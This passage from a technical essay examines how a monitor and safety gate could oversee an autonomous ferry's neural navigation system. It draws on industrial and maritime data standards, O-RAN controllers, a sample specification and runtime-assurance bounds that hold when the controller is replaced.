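When the automation server accepts the request, it also closes the outlet valve. Otherwise the tank would drain until the controller reopened the inlet. The issuer does not need these details. It never communicates directly with the automation server, and all feedback passes through the verification server. Each actor logs its messages with the time.

The model assumes that a valve moves whenever the automation server changes its variable. The feedback "implemented" therefore confirms only that the server changed the variable, and the server would send the same message if the valve were jammed. On the ferry, the log should contain the measured thrust as well as the command to stop.

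Zhao and colleagues criticise the 2025 model for leaving out the queue and for giving too little detail on how the automation server works. They also object that it gives the verification server complete knowledge of the plant's structure without discussing what this means for confidentiality. Whoever runs that server can still see trade secrets that the model hides from the issuer.

### Ship data and mobile networks

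Shipping has standards for the half of such an interface that sends data out. In ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2024) series, ISO 19847 specifies a server that collects data from a ship's machinery and shares it with other programs on board or ashore. Navigational instruments already had their own data standards, but other machinery did not. ISO 19847 covers the server's clock, its list of data channels, logs, access control and software updates. Its second edition added security requirements and a table of tests.

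ISO 19848 specifies how to name and describe the data. Each channel has an identifier and properties such as its unit and range, and each measurement has a timestamp. According to DNV's *ISO 19848*, an identifier can include the ship's IMO number, which makes it unique worldwide.

A class society that adopted Haugen's proposal could build on both standards instead of defining its own names, units and timestamps. But the standards are for collecting and sharing data, and they have no counterpart to NE 178. They are therefore enough for a monitor that records or warns, but not for one that may stop the ship.

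Mobile networks go further and let outside software act. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of network operators and equipment makers, publishes specifications for a controller on which third-party applications, called xApps, adjust base stations. The control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second, which includes the ferry's 100-millisecond cycle. An xApp can send a base station a command directly or set a policy in advance for the base station to apply by itself. If the controller fails, the base stations keep operating without it.

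Applications in O-RAN can also conflict with each other. One xApp may move phones out of a cell so that the cell can be switched off to save energy, while another moves phones into the same cell to balance the load. The controller therefore includes a function for resolving conflicts. The ferry would need one as soon as it had two monitors, because one could command a stop while the other commanded a turn.

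A bad decision by an xApp usually means slow data or dropped calls, so O-RAN's openness is not evidence that a similar design would be safe for steering. O-RAN's policies are still a useful idea for the ferry, because if the parties agree in advance what a stop request triggers, very little remains to be checked when one arrives.

### A sample specification for the ferry

Request verification suits changes that can wait. If the system delays or rejects a request to save energy, the plant runs a little less efficiently for a while. A request to stop the ferry for a canoe cannot wait, and rejecting it may cause an accident. The ferry therefore needs a shorter check, in which a small program with fixed rules, here called the gate, compares the request with conditions the parties have agreed in advance.

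The following specification is an invented example.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Signals | Ten times a second, the navigation system sends the ferry's position, speed (metres per second), heading (degrees from true north) and thrust commands (% of full thrust). It also sends the distance from the bow, bearing and speed of each obstacle. Each measurement has a 95% error margin. |
| Time | Each value carries the time of measurement. The clocks agree to within 5 milliseconds. The monitor ignores values older than 200 milliseconds. |
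| Alarm | A stop request means that the fallback controller must act now to keep the ferry 5 metres clear of an obstacle. |
| Authority | The monitor may record and warn everywhere. It may stop the ferry outside the shipping lane. Inside the lane, it may do so only if the harbour's own radar shows no ship due within two minutes. |
| Gate | The gate decides on a stop request within 100 milliseconds and informs the navigation system and the supervisor. |
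| Loss of the monitor | The monitor sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds. After five missing heartbeats, the ferry finishes its crossing at no more than 4 knots and stays at the quay. |
| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice and provides the new version's outputs for 1,000 recorded encounters. Every message includes the version number. With an untested version, the monitor may only record and warn. |
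| Logs | Both systems log every message with its sending and arrival times to the millisecond. The ferry company keeps the logs for a year. |
| Confidentiality | The monitor's developer may use the data only to build, test and run the monitor. The supplier does not have to disclose its network's weights or internal values. |
| Isolation | The monitor has its own computer and power supply. Its only route to the thrusters is through the gate. |

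The parties can use these figures to calculate how early an alarm must come. In the worst case, the data are 0.2 seconds old, the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to calculate, the gate takes 0.1 seconds and the thrusters take 1 second to reverse. At 6 knots, the ferry travels about 4 metres in these 1.4 seconds and another 23 metres while stopping. To keep the 5-metre clearance, the monitor must request a stop at least 33 metres from a stationary canoe. If it takes 3.9 seconds to gather evidence, it must start gathering it about 45 metres away.

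The rule for the shipping lane would have prevented the false stop in front of the cargo ship, which was due in just under two minutes. The gate would have rejected the stop request and passed on a warning instead. The rule uses traffic data from the harbour's radar because a fault in the navigation system could otherwise block the request meant to correct it. However, the rule also prevents the monitor from forcing a stop for a canoe in the lane when a ship is close.

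Urgent security fixes, which cannot wait 30 days, are handled through the version number. The supplier can install a fix at once, but the monitor then loses its authority to stop the ferry until the monitor's developer has tested the new version. During that time, the ferry depends on the navigation system alone, so the flag state would have to accept that the ferry is safe enough without the monitor.

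### Trade secrets

A supplier may fear that the interface will reveal how its product works. NAMUR's architecture offers some protection because outside programs receive only selected data. According to Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178, the feedback should give the issuer of a request its status without revealing anything about the system's internals.

Rejecting a request without revealing information is difficult in practice. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, one request was rejected with the explanation that the required person was not present, which an outsider could use to find out when a plant is unattended. Even a plain "rejected" reveals information. An issuer can narrow down a hidden limit about a thousandfold in ten requests by repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range. The gate can restrict the number of requests and keep the reasons in a log that only the plant's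 owner can read, but the monitor's developer then has less information for finding faults in its product.

Under the sample specification, the supplier must share the navigation system's outputs but not the network that produces them. A determined competitor could train a copy of the network on a year of such outputs, so the supplier still needs a contract that forbids this. In return, the supplier doesn't have to negotiate separately with each monitor's developer about what to disclose.

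### One interface as a shared weakness

If every ferry uses the same interface, a flaw in it affects all of them. OPC UA illustrates the risk. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), an internet-wide study of insecure installations, describes the protocol's design as secure but warns that settings can greatly affect its security. Zhao and colleagues note that OPC UA is not secure by default, although Germany's information security agency considers its protective mechanisms sufficient.

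A common standard can pass an expert review and still leave many ships exposed, because each yard has to configure it correctly. If every pair of companies used a different connection instead, an attacker would have to break each one separately, but each would be tested much less. A single well-tested interface is probably the better choice if the standard prescribes safe settings and the outward path is physically one-way. An attacker who takes over a monitor can then do harm only through the gate, which can limit the harm by accepting only a few kinds of request. False stops alone could still keep a ferry out of service.

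### Agreed signals without agreed meaning

Two companies can use the same signal name for different quantities. Suppose one measures heading from true north and the other from magnetic north, and the two differ by 5 degrees in this harbour. After the ferry travels 300 metres, the monitor's prediction of its position would be off by 26 metres.

ISO 19848 reduces such errors but does not remove them. It allows organisations to define their own naming rules, and its first edition included one set from the Japanese ship machinery association and another from DNV. A person also has to match each channel on a ship to a standard name. DNV's *Guidelines* (2023) call this person a "labeler". If the labeler assigns the name for distance from the bow to a channel that measures distance from the antenna, every message from that channel will contain the wrong distance while still complying with the standard.

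Tests with known answers can find many of these mistakes. A class society could publish 20 recorded crossings with the correct value of each signal, and an installation would pass only if it reproduced those values. Such tests work for distances and headings, but a danger score has no correct value to compare with, only a record of what happened next.

### Internal states behind a fixed interface

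A fixed interface may omit the signals a monitor needs most. For example, a monitor that predicts errors from the navigation network's internal activations cannot work with the signals in the sample specification. Standards also change slowly. The first edition of ISO 19847 appeared in 2018 and the second in 2024, while a supplier may replace its neural network several times in that time.

The standard could allow optional signals. A supplier that does not want to reveal the network's activations could instead send the scores of the two most likely obstacle types. If "canoe" scores 48% and "log" scores 46%, the monitor can detect that the network is uncertain. The monitor would still miss cases in which the network is confident but wrong.

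However, access to internal states ties the monitor to one version of the navigation network. A monitor that uses only the ferry's physical state and surroundings is more likely to remain valid when the supplier changes the controller.

### Does a guarantee survive a new controller?

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is the case. The paper considers a gate that approves or blocks the controller's commands, like the decision module in the Simplex architecture. Its main result is an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome. This limit stays the same when someone retrains or replaces the controller, even during a run.

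The limit depends on how the gate approves commands. Suppose it tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5% of dangerous ones. If the navigation system responds to a rejection by proposing another dangerous route, the gate may wrongly approve that one. With ten dangerous proposals and independent errors, the probability that the gate approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals it is about 92%. A new version of the navigation system that makes more proposals would therefore weaken the protection, even with the same gate.

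Wan and colleagues' solution is for the gate to calculate the whole set of permitted commands first, for example all speeds below 2 metres per second on headings between 80 and 110 degrees. The relevant error is then that the set contains any dangerous command at all. If this has a probability of at most *a*ₜ in cycle *t*, then

P(unsafe outcome) ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_T + η,

where *T* is the number of cycles and η is the remaining risk in the safety case for the fallback. The controller does not appear in the formula. It affects only how often the fallback has to take over.

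A risk of one in a billion per cycle adds up to about 20% over the ferry's nearly 200 million cycles a year. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the gate use fixed rules to calculate the permitted set from an estimate of the ferry's state. If a single guarantee covers the estimate for the whole period, the calculation adds no risk.

That guarantee must cover all the measurements together. The sample specification has 13 values: two for the ferry's position, one each for its speed and heading, and nine for three obstacles. If each value has a separate 95% margin and the errors are independent, all 13 are within their margins only 51% of the time. A specification meant to support this kind of guarantee should state a joint margin instead.

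The result also restricts which data the gate may rely on. The gate may use a warning from the navigation system to forbid more commands, because this only shrinks the set of permitted commands. It may not skip a check when the navigation system reports high confidence, because a faulty new version could always report high confidence. For the same reason, the gate cannot rely on the navigation system's list of obstacles to establish that the water ahead is clear, so it needs its own radar or direct access to the sensors.

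Data can flow freely in the other direction. The proof still holds if the controller sees the permitted set, so the gate can send that set to the navigation system. The supplier can then design the system to plan within the set and prevent windup.

Wan and colleagues also proved that no gate can compensate for poor observations. Suppose a log that the ferry may run over and a canoe that it must avoid look almost the same to the sensors. Let *a* be the probability that the gate permits the ferry to continue when the object is a canoe, and β the probability that it forbids this when the object is a log. If δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable, then

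*a* + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ at 0.1 and *a* at 5%, β is at least 85%, so the gate would needlessly block the ferry for most logs. To avoid this, the system can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as steering around the object, or use the fallback.

These are mathematical results, and Wan and colleagues leave open how to calculate the permitted set for a real vehicle. They also assume a single gate that the controller cannot bypass. If separate gates controlled the thrusters and the power supply, someone would have to redo the calculation. The guarantee still holds if the controller is replaced, but it may not hold if the ferry itself is modified. For example, if the ferry company adds a battery that lengthens the stopping distance, the old permitted set may contain dangerous commands.

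The neural network that scores danger on the ferry does not meet these conditions. Its measured miss rate can change with every new version of the navigation system, as it did for the robot arm in the simulation by Guan and colleagues. The supplier could update the navigation system without a new safety argument only if the gate enforced a permitted set of this kind. With a learned monitor alone, the update rules in the specification are still necessary.

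### Which disputes the interface settles

A standard interface would most clearly affect the dispute about an update. The log records which version was running and whether the supplier announced it. If the supplier gave notice and the monitor kept its authority without being retested, the fault lies with whoever approved the monitor for that version.

A standard interface would also help when a correct command arrives late and the ferry hits the quay. The command's sending and arrival times show where the delay occurred. The isolation rule removes the most likely cause, a monitor that competes with the thruster control for memory. If the ferry company ignores the rule and installs both programs on one computer, it is clearly responsible for that decision.

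After a suspected false stop, the log shows the monitor's request, the gate's approval and the rule that applied, but people can still dispute whether the stop was false.

The interface helps least when the monitor misses a failure. It can show that the monitor received correct data on the canoe and did not react, but it cannot show whether the true miss rate is higher than the stated one. It also does not determine who compensates the canoeist.

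The gate also creates a dispute over responsibility. If it rejects a stop request in the shipping lane and the ferry hits a canoe, the monitor's developer can show that the monitor worked, and the supplier can reply that it did not write the rule. The dispute is then about who set the two-minute limit. If the ferry company set it when adding the monitor, it may have been the party least able to judge whether the limit was right.
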